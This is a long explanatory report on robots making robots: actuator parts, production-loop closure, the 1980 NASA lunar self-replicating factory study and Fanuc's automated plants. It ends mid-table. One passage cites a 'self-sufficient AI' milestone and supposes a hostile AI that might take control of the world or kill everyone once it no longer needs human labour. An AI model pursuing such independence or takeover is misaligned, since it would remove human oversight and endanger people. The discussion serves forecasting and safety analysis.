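# Robots Manufacturing Robots and the Closure of Their Production Loop

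## What a robot is made of and what closing the loop means

Robots have helped to manufacture other robots since the early 1980s. *Brother Robot*, a May 1981 newspaper feature by Cooper, described Fujitsu Fanuc's $45 million plant on the slopes of Mount Fuji, where 30 robots helped to make 350 robots a month. Staff came in for eight hours a day. For the other sixteen, the robots worked automatically while one employee watched on video cameras, and the company had already developed a robot to replace that employee. Forty-five years later, robots do much more of this work, but no robot factory makes robots from raw materials or runs entirely without people. Robot makers still buy gears, bearings, magnets, chips and cables from other firms, which in turn buy their machines and materials from others.

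The production loop is the whole chain of work and materials that yields robots, together with the machines that make their parts. How much of it robots could take over depends first on what a robot contains. The units that move the joints are by far the largest cost in a humanoid, according to *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, an April 2026 analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey.

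### One joint, taken apart

A joint connects two rigid parts of a robot and lets one move relative to the other. An actuator is the unit that moves the joint. A full-size humanoid typically has dozens of degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), and each needs its own actuator, according to a market study reported in Robotics 24/7's *Joint actuators play a crucial role in humanoid robot power*.

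Inside the actuator, an electric motor turns electrical energy into rotation. In the usual design, a ring of copper coils faces a rotor that carries permanent magnets. Current in the coils creates a magnetic field that pulls on the magnets, and electronics switch the current from coil to coil to keep the pull a little ahead of the rotor. Stronger magnets give more torque, or turning force, for the same size and current, so robot makers favour rare-earth magnets, usually an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron.

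A small motor spins fast with little torque, but a limb needs to move slowly with more torque. A precision gearbox called a reducer converts one to the other. An ideal 100:1 reducer divides the speed by 100 and multiplies the torque by 100, though a real one loses some of the added torque to friction. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes three main types: planetary gearboxes for load-bearing joints such as the thighs; cycloidal reducers (also called RV reducers), which are common in elbows; and compact strain wave gears for tight spaces such as wrists and fingers.

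Designers differ on how much gearing a joint should have. According to the review *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), robots have traditionally used high gear ratios to produce torque, but better motors now let some joints move quickly and accurately with ratios below 10:1. The choice affects the production loop because less gearing puts greater demands on a robot's motors and therefore on their magnets.

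Other joints use a screw. The motor turns the screw, which moves a nut in a straight line with great force, and the nut pushes on a lever across the joint. Balls or threaded rollers carry the load between the screw and the nut, and the version with rollers is called a planetary roller screw. RHP Friends, a 54-kilogram humanoid built for trials in nursing, uses pairs of linear actuators to drive linkages of this general kind. According to *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024), this design was chosen because the linkage is stiffer than a conventional joint with a gear reducer and withstands impacts better.

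Bearings keep the turning parts aligned and carry their load with little friction. *AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a two-armed research robot, specifies a crossed-roller bearing at the output of each of the larger arm motors. Each roller in such a bearing sits at right angles to the next, so one bearing can take loads from several directions at once.

An encoder measures the angle of a shaft. Drive electronics compare that measurement with the target angle from the robot's computer and feed current to the coils to reduce the difference. According to *Articulations (Legs and arms)*, from the chip maker STMicroelectronics, the electronics must also detect faults, keep the joint from overheating, and measure the current, which they need to do to control torque. Some joints also have a torque sensor, which measures the load directly, or a brake, which holds the limb when the power goes off.

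Finally, cable carries power and signals. How much of it a robot needs depends on where the designer puts the electronics. In the open-source humanoid described in *Arcadian* (2026), every actuator contains its own driver and exchanges commands with the main computer over a shared data line. AthenaZero's designers put the drivers in the torso to keep the arms light, so they had to run a bundle of cables to each motor.

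Even a modest robot joint has many parts. iCub Tech's *ergoCub1 joints*, the parts documentation for a research humanoid, lists those that make the head nod. The joint has a small direct-current motor with a built-in encoder, then a belt drive that reduces the speed by a ratio of 28 to 18, a 100:1 strain wave reducer, a cable drive with a ratio of 31.7 to 30.5, and a second encoder that measures the angle of the joint itself. Together, the three stages make the motor turn about 160 times as far as the neck. The motor comes from one specialist firm, Faulhaber, and the strain wave reducer from another, Harmonic Drive.

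### The rest of the machine

A robot's frame is made of rigid links, connected at joints and moved by actuators. A humanoid also carries a battery, cameras and other sensors, a computer, and circuit boards for power and communication. A wire harness, a pre-assembled bundle of wires and connectors, links these parts. Hands are almost a separate product, with their own small actuators and touch sensors. The battery limits how long the robot can work. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* gives operating times of four hours for Apollo, a humanoid from the American firm Apptronik, and two hours for the G1 from China's Unitree.

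McKinsey points out that batteries and computers for humanoid robots can come from factories that already supply the electric car and consumer electronics industries at scale, while actuators depend on one of the least developed groups of suppliers.

Most robots in factories today are not humanoids. The standards body ISO (2021) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", programmable in three or more axes, for use in industrial automation. In practice this is usually an arm on a fixed base, often with six joints, that runs on mains power and has its controller in a nearby cabinet, so it needs no battery or legs. USCC's *Humanoid Robots* (2024), written by the staff of a US congressional commission, distinguishes humanoids by their resemblance to people and their combination of locomotion, dexterity and intelligence. The term here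 includes humanoids that roll on wheels.

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms and about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The arms that help build robots mostly work at stations that engineers have laid out for a particular job. Humanoids interest people who think about the production loop because so much of the remaining work uses spaces and tools designed for human bodies, though humanoids may not be the best machines for all of it. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast an automated economy might grow, Forethought expects many early robot workers to have human form so that they can use these spaces and tools, and later ones to take other forms as engineers redesign the equipment around them.

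### Four levels of robots making robots

The phrase "robots making robots" can refer to work at any of four levels. The first is final assembly, which joins finished parts into a robot and tests it. The second is making those parts, which includes cutting gears, winding motors and placing chips on circuit boards. The third is making the machines that make the parts, such as lathes, gear grinders, coil winders and the equipment in chip plants. The fourth is mining and refining raw materials and producing steel, copper, magnet alloys and silicon from them.

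The reducer in a robot's knee depends on every stage of production, from mining to assembly. A worker or a machine on the assembly line bolts it into the leg after a parts factory has cut and ground its teeth to tolerances of micrometres. The grinder came from another factory and also contains motors, bearings, encoders and circuit boards. The steel was made from ore and small amounts of other metals from other mines.

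When news reports say that robots are building robots, they usually mean final assembly. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year. Its own robots unstack, load and carry materials there alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). For assembly, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists collaborative arms (which can safely share a space with people), rotating worktables and lifting aids called power-assist manipulators. Neither report describes a humanoid fitting parts together.

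Fanuc also uses robots at earlier stages of production. Its *Introduction of Factories* describes robot cells that machine robot parts unattended through nights and weekends, and robots that assemble units for the company's machine tools. But robot makers mostly buy their raw materials, as other manufacturers do.

Forethought expects many different machines, spread over a number of factories, to supply one another with parts, so that only the group as a whole can reproduce. It considers a single robot that builds a copy of itself unlikely. For example, a robot industry that makes its own reducers needs gear grinders, and to make those it needs bearings, encoders and castings, and the machines that produce them. The list is finite because the same kinds of machine and component recur, but it soon includes a large part of modern industry.

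### Automation is one thing and closure another

Closure is the degree to which a production system can make everything it is made of. Replication theory distinguishes several kinds of closure and several ways to measure it. Closure is different from full automation, which means that a factory runs with no people in it. A factory can have either without the other, but the two are easily confused because both suggest a self-sufficient factory.

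Fanuc's sheet-metal factory is largely automated but has very little closure. It makes the cabinets that house robot controllers, and robots in its first building have cut, bent, welded and painted the metal since 2000, according to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*. The company now aims to run the factory for long hours "with minimal staff", so some people remain. Even with no staff, the factory would make only cabinets, and it could not replace its own cutting machines, let alone the chips that control them.

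The world economy as a whole is the best example of closure without automation. It has no outside supplier and makes every lathe, truck and chip it uses from ores, air, water and energy, but people work at every stage. On a smaller scale, a robot maker that buys its gear supplier raises its closure even if it replaces no workers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, has proposed a test for the automation side. In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks how far output in a sector would fall if everyone in it stopped working. She argues that the answer is 100% in every major sector and always has been. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised farm yields enormously, but they would produce nothing without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could first produce anything in a sector, however slowly. Her test also shows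 why figures for the share of a job that machines do can mislead. People and machines depend on each other, so removing the machines might cut output by 90% and removing the people might cut it by 100%.

Closing the production loop with robots would require both properties at once, across a boundary that includes the mines and the chip plants. An impressive factory tour is therefore weak evidence that the loop is closed, because it shows automation inside one building, and the harder steps may happen at a supplier three firms away.

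### Why it matters

Closing the loop matters partly because it affects how fast the stock of robots can grow. Suppose that each robot could, in a year's work, produce one more robot and everything that goes into it. A stock of 1,000 would become 2,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and about a million after ten. Now suppose that the robots can make everything except one type of gear, and that an outside supplier ships enough of those gears for 1,000 robots a year. The stock then grows by at most 1,000 a year, reaching no more than 11,000 after ten years. The one missing part makes growth linear instead of exponential until the supplier expands or someone redesigns the robots to work without the gear.

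Real suppliers do expand, so the actual path would lie between these two. Forethought tentatively estimates that a self-reproducing robot stock would take about a year to double for the first time, given today's physical technology and abundant AI to direct the work. Denain and Rivière mostly leave the feedback out of their production estimates, reasoning that it would matter only once many capable robots were already at work.

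The other reason concerns AI systems, which run on hardware that people build, power and repair. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra defined a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems, together with all its physical infrastructure, that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. She is interested in this milestone partly because of the danger of a hostile AI. A system that killed everyone before reaching it would also shut itself down. She adds that such a system might still take control of the world earlier, while it depended on people for some physical tasks.

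Estimates of when this could happen vary widely. In a published debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap comes from different views of the physical chain. Cotra believes that humanoids are limited mainly by their control software, which is improving quickly, and that general-purpose robots could take on the many remaining odd jobs once it is good enough. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough, especially their hands, durability and repair costs. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. He also argues that this remaining work is spread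 across the world, so if a mine in Chile needs someone on site, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and she would like a detailed map of which steps in the chain are done by people and which by machines.

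## Replication theory and the 1980 NASA lunar factory study

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had earlier modeled an economy growing at its maximum rate, answered two logical objections to the idea of a self-copying machine after the Second World War. Some critics held that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, so each generation would be cruder than the last. Others saw an infinite regress, because a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself, but the description is part of the machine and so must also contain a description of the description, and so on.

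### A constructor in a store of parts

Von Neumann's informal account, the kinematic machine, is close to what people now picture when they talk of robots making robots. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe it as a machine with an arm and a memory tape that moves through a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part and checks whether it is the one the tape specifies. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. When it has the right part, it finds the next, joins the two as the tape directs, and continues until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

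The machine first follows the instructions on the tape, then copies the tape symbol by symbol without interpreting it, much as a cell does with its DNA. This avoids the regress because the tape doesn't need to include a description of itself along with its description of the machine.

Von Neumann set four requirements for such a machine:

- Logical universality: it can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can, so it can follow complex instructions.
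- Construction capability: it can handle matter, energy and information of the same sort as it consists of.
- Constructional universality: given a finite number of kinds of part, and as many of each kind as it needs, it can build any machine that those parts allow.
- Self-reproduction: the constructor is itself one of the machines that the parts allow, so with its own description on the tape it can build another constructor.

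Von Neumann proved that a machine could meet all four requirements, but only in a second, more abstract model. This model is an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Each square changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours, and building something means changing the states of squares. The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but the model leaves out weight, wear and machining.

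The kinematic machine relies on a supply of finished parts, which is a different weakness and the one that matters for robot factories. Freitas and Gilbreath illustrate it with a row of identical industrial robots, all complete except that every robot but the last lacks a fuse. The last robot takes a fuse from a conveyor and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but whoever built the other robots did nearly all the work. A machine at the opposite extreme could copy itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that self-reproduction is a matter of degree, and they suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. They cite an estimate of about a million bits for von Neumann's grid machine, and put a lunar factory that starts from raw soil at up to a million million bits.

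On this scale, a humanoid that bolted finished actuators to a finished torso would sit fairly near the robot with the fuse.

### The hundred-ton seed

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought researchers together at the University of Santa Clara in California to study automation in space. One group, the Replicating Systems Concepts Team, tried to replace von Neumann's free parts with lunar soil. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), its members were Georg von Tiesenhausen, Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas and Richard Laing, who led the team and had worked on the theory of machine reproduction.

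The study's main design was the Lunar Manufacturing Facility. A lander would deliver a 100-ton "seed", which would unpack itself over a year into a disc 120 metres across and then make another 100 tons of its own machinery every year. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and return the factory's waste to the pit as landfill.

| Subsystem | Work | Mass, tons |
|---|---|---|
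| Transponder network | Radio beacons by which mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, grade and tow | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and reagents from soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts, cuts and finishes parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Joins, stores, carries and repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
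| Central computer | Directs the whole factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies power from a roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

Estimates of the power demand ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7, mostly for chemical processing. The low estimates are too low, because a fabrication sector of 137 kilograms cannot include the equipment for making chips. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the printed study, puts that equipment at 7,000 kilograms and perhaps 20 kilowatts, based on a personal communication.

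The team chose the one-year replication time as a trial value, then sized the machinery to meet it. The figure is therefore not independent evidence for later estimates, such as Forethought's, that a first doubling would take about a year. The team also chose the seed's mass of 100 tons, which it judged that foreseeable NASA launches could carry to the Moon and which lay between the figures in earlier studies.

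The team also examined an alternative that von Tiesenhausen and his colleague Wesley Darbro had worked out in July 1980. Their factory builds complete copies of itself at new sites, instead of spreading outwards as a single factory. In one plan, each factory makes three copies and then turns to useful products, so there are 40 factories after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). The reference version needed a solar power station with an output of tens of gigawatts, thousands of times more than the seed.

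### What closure requires

Freitas and Zachary split closure into three kinds. Matter closure means the system can carry out every operation on materials that its own construction requires. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, for that construction. Information closure means it can direct and control all the work. A factory might have any of these without the others. If people on Earth steered the lunar factory by remote control, it would still copy its hardware but would lack information closure. The team also considered letting people live in the factory and help it reproduce, and observed that machine economies that include people can replicate too.

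A "closed" system still takes in sunlight and soil continuously, as the laws of thermodynamics require, but it gathers them itself.

Each kind of closure then has to pass three tests:

- Qualitative closure: can the system make every part?
- Quantitative closure: can it make enough of each?
- Throughput closure: can it make them fast enough?

A robot factory that needs 40 kinds of bearing but can make only 39 fails the qualitative test. If it can make all 40 but has steel for only half the bearings in a copy of itself, it fails the quantitative test. If it has enough steel but grinding the bearings would take ten years and the plan allows one, it fails on throughput. The distinction is useful because a missing kind of part requires a new machine, while slow production may require only more machines of a kind the factory already has.

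Each new machine brings parts that something else must make, so the team proposed an iterative design procedure. Engineers would go through assembly, parts, materials, minerals, transport, inspection, storage, repair, computing and energy, checking whether the system could do every required task, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. Where it could not, they would add machinery and start again. Once everything closed, they would repeat the process to remove whatever the factory did not need. The team called the procedure cumbersome.

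A system with only partial closure must get the rest of what it needs from outside. Freitas and Zachary call these supplies "vitamin parts", after the substances a body needs in small quantities but cannot make. Their examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are hard to make but light enough to ship. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 90 to 96% closure was attainable, leaving 4 to 10% for vitamin parts. But those studies concerned factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves.

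Freitas and Gilbreath define the Tukey ratio as the mass of external supplies divided by the mass of all the inputs that replication needs, so it is zero for a fully closed system. Measuring by mass suits a lunar base, where the cost of delivery depends on weight, but it understates how much a machine relies on outside supplies when its hardest parts to make are small. For a present-day robot, a ratio based on cost or type of part could be very different from the one based on mass.

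### Whether the list of parts ends

In the team's analysis, whether the list of reducers, gear grinders, bearings and so on ever ends depends only on r, the average number of new kinds of part that each part on the list adds to it.

Suppose that a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part. The machines that make them contain r × 1,000 kinds not yet on the list, the machines that make those contain r² × 1,000 more, and so on. The total is

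1,000 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

The list ends at 2,000 kinds of part when r is 0.5, 10,000 when r is 0.9, and 100,000 when r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list grows without limit and no finite factory can achieve closure.

In practice r should fall as the list grows, because the same parts recur, and the world economy shows that the list does end. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They argued that taking apart every existing machine would yield a finite number of kinds of part. One operation can often make several kinds, so there are fewer operations than kinds of part, and fewer machines than operations.

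This argument is sound but weak, because a finite list can still be as long as a catalogue of every part made in the world. Closure on a practical scale needs a short list, and the team gave no value for r. Freitas and Zachary conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

One appendix to the study describes a maker of farm and paper-mill machinery that its author had visited, which had a machine shop, a foundry, an assembly hall and a shop for repairing its own tools. The author thought most of this complex could duplicate itself with human help. Combining the lathe, mill and drill in one standardised machine would reduce the number of different machines needed, and mobile robots, mostly made by the shop, could replace the operators. But the shop would still have to buy its computer chips, and probably its abrasives, electric motors or drive belts, furnace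 equipment and steel stock. Apart from the steel, these resemble the "vitamin" parts that the lunar factory would import from Earth.

### Closure of the elements

For raw materials the team could do an actual calculation. It starts from the extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that a factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of product. For an element n,

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ),

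where Oₙ is the element's share of the product by mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the efficiency of extraction, which the team set at 0.93 throughout. If the same soil passes through one process after another until it has given up every element, the factory as a whole needs only as much soil as its most demanding element. The overall ratio R for full closure is therefore the largest of the Rₙ.

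Now suppose that the factory processes only R kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The closure that each element contributes is

Cₙ = Oₙ, if R is at least Rₙ;

Cₙ = Oₙ × (R / Rₙ), if R is smaller.

Adding up Cₙ over all the elements gives the closure of the whole, from 0 to 1.

The factory needs nitrogen for ammonia, nitric acid and the gas around its plaster moulds. Soil from the lunar plains contains 95.4 parts per million of it. If nitrogen makes up 0.4% of the seed's needs, then Rₙ = 0.004 / (0.93 × 0.0000954), or about 45, so the factory must process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its own mass to get all its nitrogen. If it processes only 14 kilograms, it gets 14/45 of the nitrogen, which contributes 0.12 percentage points to closure instead of 0.4. Total closure falls by only 0.28 percentage points, but the factory lacks more than two-thirds of the nitrogen it needs.

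The team ran the calculation for three compositions. Full closure required an R of 2,984 for the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, 1,631 for the 28 elements in "demandite" (an average of the non-fuel minerals that people consume), and 45 for the 18 elements in the lunar design. In all three cases, closure passed 90% at an R of 2 to 14.

Most of a machine's mass consists of common elements, so the last few per cent of closure depend on scarce ones and require far more raw material. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is half aluminium would need about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply that half. If the machine were also 1% copper, the copper alone would require about 750 kilograms, because the soil contains only 14.4 parts per million. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that going from 90% to 100% closure would take between ten and a thousand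 times as much raw material. They concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might often be more economical.

A factory that needs more soil also takes longer to copy itself. At the working value of R = 40, the seed's two mining robots had to deliver about 4,000 tons of soil a year. By the study's estimate, a factory built to extract all 84 elements would take between 100 and 1,000 years to copy itself. Even in the frugal design, the planned reagents would use 95% of the available hydrogen, leaving 5% for leaks and other losses.

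The figure of about 45 for full closure probably follows largely from the study's starting assumption. The chemistry appendix assumes R = 40 and works out how much of each element the soil would yield at that rate. For nitrogen, this is 400 kilograms a year, or 0.4% of the seed's mass. Putting that 0.4% back into the formula gives 45 rather than 40 because of the 93% efficiency and some rounding of the soil data. The same procedure gives lower values for the other scarce elements. It therefore seems likely that the team based its requirements for scarce elements on what the soil could supply.

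The choice of elements matters more for robots. The 18 include iron, aluminium, silicon and titanium, but neither copper nor neodymium, so the lunar factory could not have made the usual robot motor, which has copper coils and neodymium magnets. It was to use aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt, and iron as its only magnetic material. The designers reached closure on paper by giving up materials that the lunar soil could not readily supply.

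Mines on Earth extract ores in which geological processes have already concentrated the metal above its level in average soil, and a factory can buy from mines on several continents. A low closure of elements is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a robot industry on Earth than it would be on the Moon, but this reasoning does not extend to parts.

### How fast the factory would grow

Freitas and Gilbreath tabulate two paths of growth. In simple doubling, each factory unit spends a year on its own copy, and the copy starts work when it is complete. With a year for setting up the seed, the time T needed to reach N units is

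T = 1 + log₂N.

After ten years there are 2⁹, or 512, units, which can make 51,200 tons a year if each makes 100. The printed formula for output, P = 100 log₂N, is a mistake. It would give 900 tons for 512 units, while the table uses 100 × N.

In the cooperative version, every existing unit helps to build the next one, so each copy takes less time than the one before:

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

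With cooperation, ten years give about 12,400 units and 1.2 million tons a year. This is ordinary exponential growth with a shorter doubling time, though the team called it "fast exponential" growth. For large N the sum is about ln N + 0.577, so N is about 0.56 × eᵀ. The stock multiplies by e, or 2.72, each year and doubles every ln 2 = 0.69 years. Bank interest works the same way. At 100% a year, a deposit doubles if the bank adds the interest once, at the end of the year, but grows 2.72-fold if the bank adds it continuously. Each factory makes its own mass in a year with or without cooperation, which only puts the new machinery to work sooner.

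The cooperative figure of 12,400 units also appears to leave out the setup year. If one seed makes its own mass in a year, the first copy takes a year, the second half a year and the third a third of a year, and continuing this series to 12,400 units takes all ten years. Setting aside one of those years for unpacking leaves nine for growth, which yields about 4,550 units.

These are working years, and ten of them span twenty calendar years in the table, probably because a solar-powered plant on the Moon is in darkness half the time. In calendar time, the cooperative factory doubles about every 17 months and the simple one every two years.

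Both paths assume that thousands of factories can share the work without delay and never run out of room. Vidya Taneja and Peter Walsh, in a paper for the summer study, argued that units packed side by side soon enclose one another, so that only those at the edge can add neighbours and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. The team replied that roads and channels through the factory could keep the interior supplied.

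Both paths also assume full closure. If 5% of each copy's mass had to come from Earth, growing from 256 units to 512 in a year would require 1,280 tons of vitamins, nearly thirteen times the mass of the original seed. The next year's doubling would require twice as much. Growth would then depend on the outside supplier, as it would if just one type of gear had to be imported.

### The missing parts list

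The team computed closure for chemical elements, which does not show that the factory could make every part. A factory with enough iron, carbon and chromium for bearing steel may still be unable to make a bearing.

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* states that a proof of parts closure would need a list of every type and size of part in the seed, down to the screws and washers, with the number of each. Someone would then have to show that the factory could make them all within a year. The appendix estimates that such an analysis would take tens of thousands of working hours even for the simplest systems, and no such parts list existed for the seed.

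The appendix instead offers a plausibility argument. It argues that machines in space will consist of much the same kinds of parts as machines on Earth, so if the factory can make each general kind, it can probably make itself. The examples include bolts, nuts, pulleys, shafts, springs, pipes, hoses and bushings, which are plain sleeves for a shaft to turn in. The list omits gears and ball and roller bearings, which are among the parts a robot's joints depend on most.

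The appendix assumes that the average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, so a 100-ton seed would contain a million parts. It also assumes about 1,000 copies of each part, which gives 1,000 types. A casting robot would shape 100 plaster moulds in each 52-minute cycle, which is roughly one every 30 seconds, or about a million a year. This is a reasonable check on throughput, but only for castings of average size and no special difficulty.

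Precision is a harder test of closure. The team picked four basic processes from about 300 in common use: plaster casting, laser machining, metal vapour deposition, and extrusion. Plaster casting holds small dimensions to about a tenth of a millimetre. Lasers would finish the roughly 10% of parts that needed greater accuracy, cutting to about a hundredth of a millimetre per centimetre under close control. The teeth of a robot's reducer need finer tolerances still, measured in micrometres. In the appendix, the team advises designers to specify no more accuracy than a part needs, which makes closure easier, but does not settle whether a good robot arm can be built entirely from loosely fitting parts.

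Control was another gap, because the design called for machine intelligence that, according to another appendix, was beyond the technology of 1980 but within reach in two or three decades. The team saw encouraging signs in industry, above all in Fujitsu Fanuc's plan for a plant where robots would make robots, but it based its case for information closure mostly on counts of computer memory. It estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. A cheap memory card now holds that much, so storage proved easier to achieve than the machine intelligence.

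### Building up closure in stages

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro proposed testing self-replication experimentally in four phases. In the first, as in von Neumann's scheme, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to build another to prove that it had inherited the ability. In the second, the robot would assemble other useful products from supplied parts. In the third, it would receive only bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make both the parts and the machines that produce them. In the fourth, it would start from ores and soil. They expected the third phase to be much harder than the first two, and the fourth to be the hardest. Today's robot factories mostly do first-phase work, with a good deal of human help, and some of the third.

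A later model keeps the stages but does not require the first machines to be able to copy themselves. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger et al., 2013) starts with simple equipment that people on Earth operate remotely. Each generation of machines makes a larger share of the next, and imports from Earth shrink until the system closes. In its model, this takes about 20 years and as little as 12 tons of cargo landed on the Moon, about an eighth of the 1980 seed. The landed mass is smaller because Earth supplies the difficult parts until the lunar industry can make them. But the rate at which closure rises is an assumption, so the model cannot be used to estimate how long it would take to learn to make a bearing or a chip.

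## Factories where robots help to make robots

The Fanuc plan that encouraged the NASA team became a working factory within months. At a Tokyo conference in September 1980, the company announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots almost without human help. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company expected the plant to produce $70 million worth of robots and other electronic equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. After five years, it would produce $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would need.

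The plant opened in January 1981 and had 100 staff. According to *Fanuc Ltd*, a history of the company, robots and numerically controlled machine tools (which cut metal by following a program) made the parts, while the staff maintained the robots and assembled the finished products. This reversed von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's order, in which robots would assemble finished parts before they made any. Machining suits a programmed machine because the metal is clamped firmly and the cuts repeat exactly. In assembly, the parts are loose and can jam if they are slightly out of position.

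Robots later took over some of the assembly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a Fanuc plant that started in April 1998, where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors to correct position errors. The book also repeats a remark by Toth-Fejel that the 1981 plant was an economic failure and eventually closed. Fanuc's published history mentions no closure, so the claim rests on this one second-hand remark.

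Fanuc as a whole was profitable. Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987) describes its complex at Mount Fuji, where more than 400 robots slightly outnumbered the production workers. One plant there made 18,000 motors a month with 130 robots and 70 workers, about a tenth of the usual workforce. Fanuc had first redesigned the motors to have far fewer parts. It also cut a motor controller from 1,070 parts to 573 and removed all the cables, and robots then assembled it in 6 minutes instead of 90. Much of the labour saving therefore came from engineers who changed the product, and a count of workers on the factory floor does not include them.

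### Machining and sheet metal

Fanuc's factories still run longest without people in machining. Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that has made robot components since 2018. Driverless carts link its stages. At the entrance, robots use an electromagnet or a vacuum hand to pick unmachined workpieces out of a jumbled bin. The workpieces then go to one of 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. A camera finds the workpiece, and a robot hand adjusts its grip to the workpiece's size and loads it into a fixture that holds it for cutting. If the camera fails to find it, the cell tries again instead of stopping. After cutting, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the sharp edges, and a conveyor takes it to the robot factory next door.

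Inspection is less automated. Robots load parts into a machine that measures their dimensions, but FANUC says that visual inspection and checking screws are still difficult to automate.

Long unattended runs also depend on easily overlooked chores. The machine tool maker Mazak installed a Fanuc robot at a lathe in its British factory, with a target of 720 hours of unmanned operation. In *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008), Mazak's machining manager, Dave Simkin, explains that someone or something must top up the cutting fluid, supply enough spare tools and occasionally change the jaws that grip the workpiece. Mazak kept the more complex parts on a second lathe, which it saw no need to automate because an operator had to be there anyway.

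Fanuc has since automated two of Simkin's three chores. Fanuc's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant, formed in June 2024 by combining two older ones, where machines change the jaws and supply the cutting fluid. An automated warehouse feeds the cells, and the company says the process is automated from the supply of materials to shipping. Fanuc also improved the ventilation to protect workers from cutting-fluid mist, which implies that people still spend time there.

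The sheet-metal factory that makes Fanuc's controller cabinets shows how long such improvements can take. Its first building, in 2000, was the company's first attempt at full automation. By Fanuc's account, parts moved through it inefficiently and it had too many minor stoppages. Engineers rearranged the layout for a second building in 2011 and gave the robots built-in cameras. A third building, in 2016, added sensors that check the welds and the angles of the bends. In 2022 the company re-equipped the first building with wireless devices, to avoid trouble with cables, and with machines that clean the dies, a task that had been maintenance work. Although a controller cabinet is a fairly simple product, Fanuc's engineers were still removing causes of stoppages 22 years after automating all the main steps.

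### Motors, electronics and final assembly

The division of work between robots and people varies by product. In the motor factories, robots fetch parts, then assemble, test and package the motors. For servo amplifiers, which feed current to the motors, FANUC says robots do everything from fitting the circuit boards, cooling fins and fans into the housing to the final tests. A line for display units at the Mibu electronics factory is less automated. According to FANUC (2023), two collaborative robots there pass workpieces between four robot stations, while workers bring the parts and take away the output.

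FANUC (2026), a company profile, describes final assembly as an automated system in which many robots make robots. The finished machines travel automatically to a test area, run continuously for a time and are inspected before shipping. The profile does not specify how much labour goes into each robot or which assembly steps people still do.

Human workers have a clearer role in the descriptions of how Fanuc makes its machine tools. They work alongside collaborative robots to assemble spindles, the rotating shafts that hold the cutting tools. Workers and robots also assemble the heavy units of injection moulding machines and of machines that cut metal with an electrically charged wire. These products belong to the third level of the production loop, the machines that make the parts. So even within one company, making robots seems to be more automated than making the machines that robot production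 depends on. Sales may partly explain this, since automation is more worthwhile for products that sell in larger numbers.

### What Fanuc makes and what it probably buys

The same profile lists Fanuc's factories, which cover a larger share of a robot than most assembly plants would.

| Part of the robot | Fanuc's own production |
|---|---|
| Motors | Casts, presses and machines parts; assembles and tests |
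| Motor sensors, presumably encoders | Makes them at Hayato, in southern Japan |
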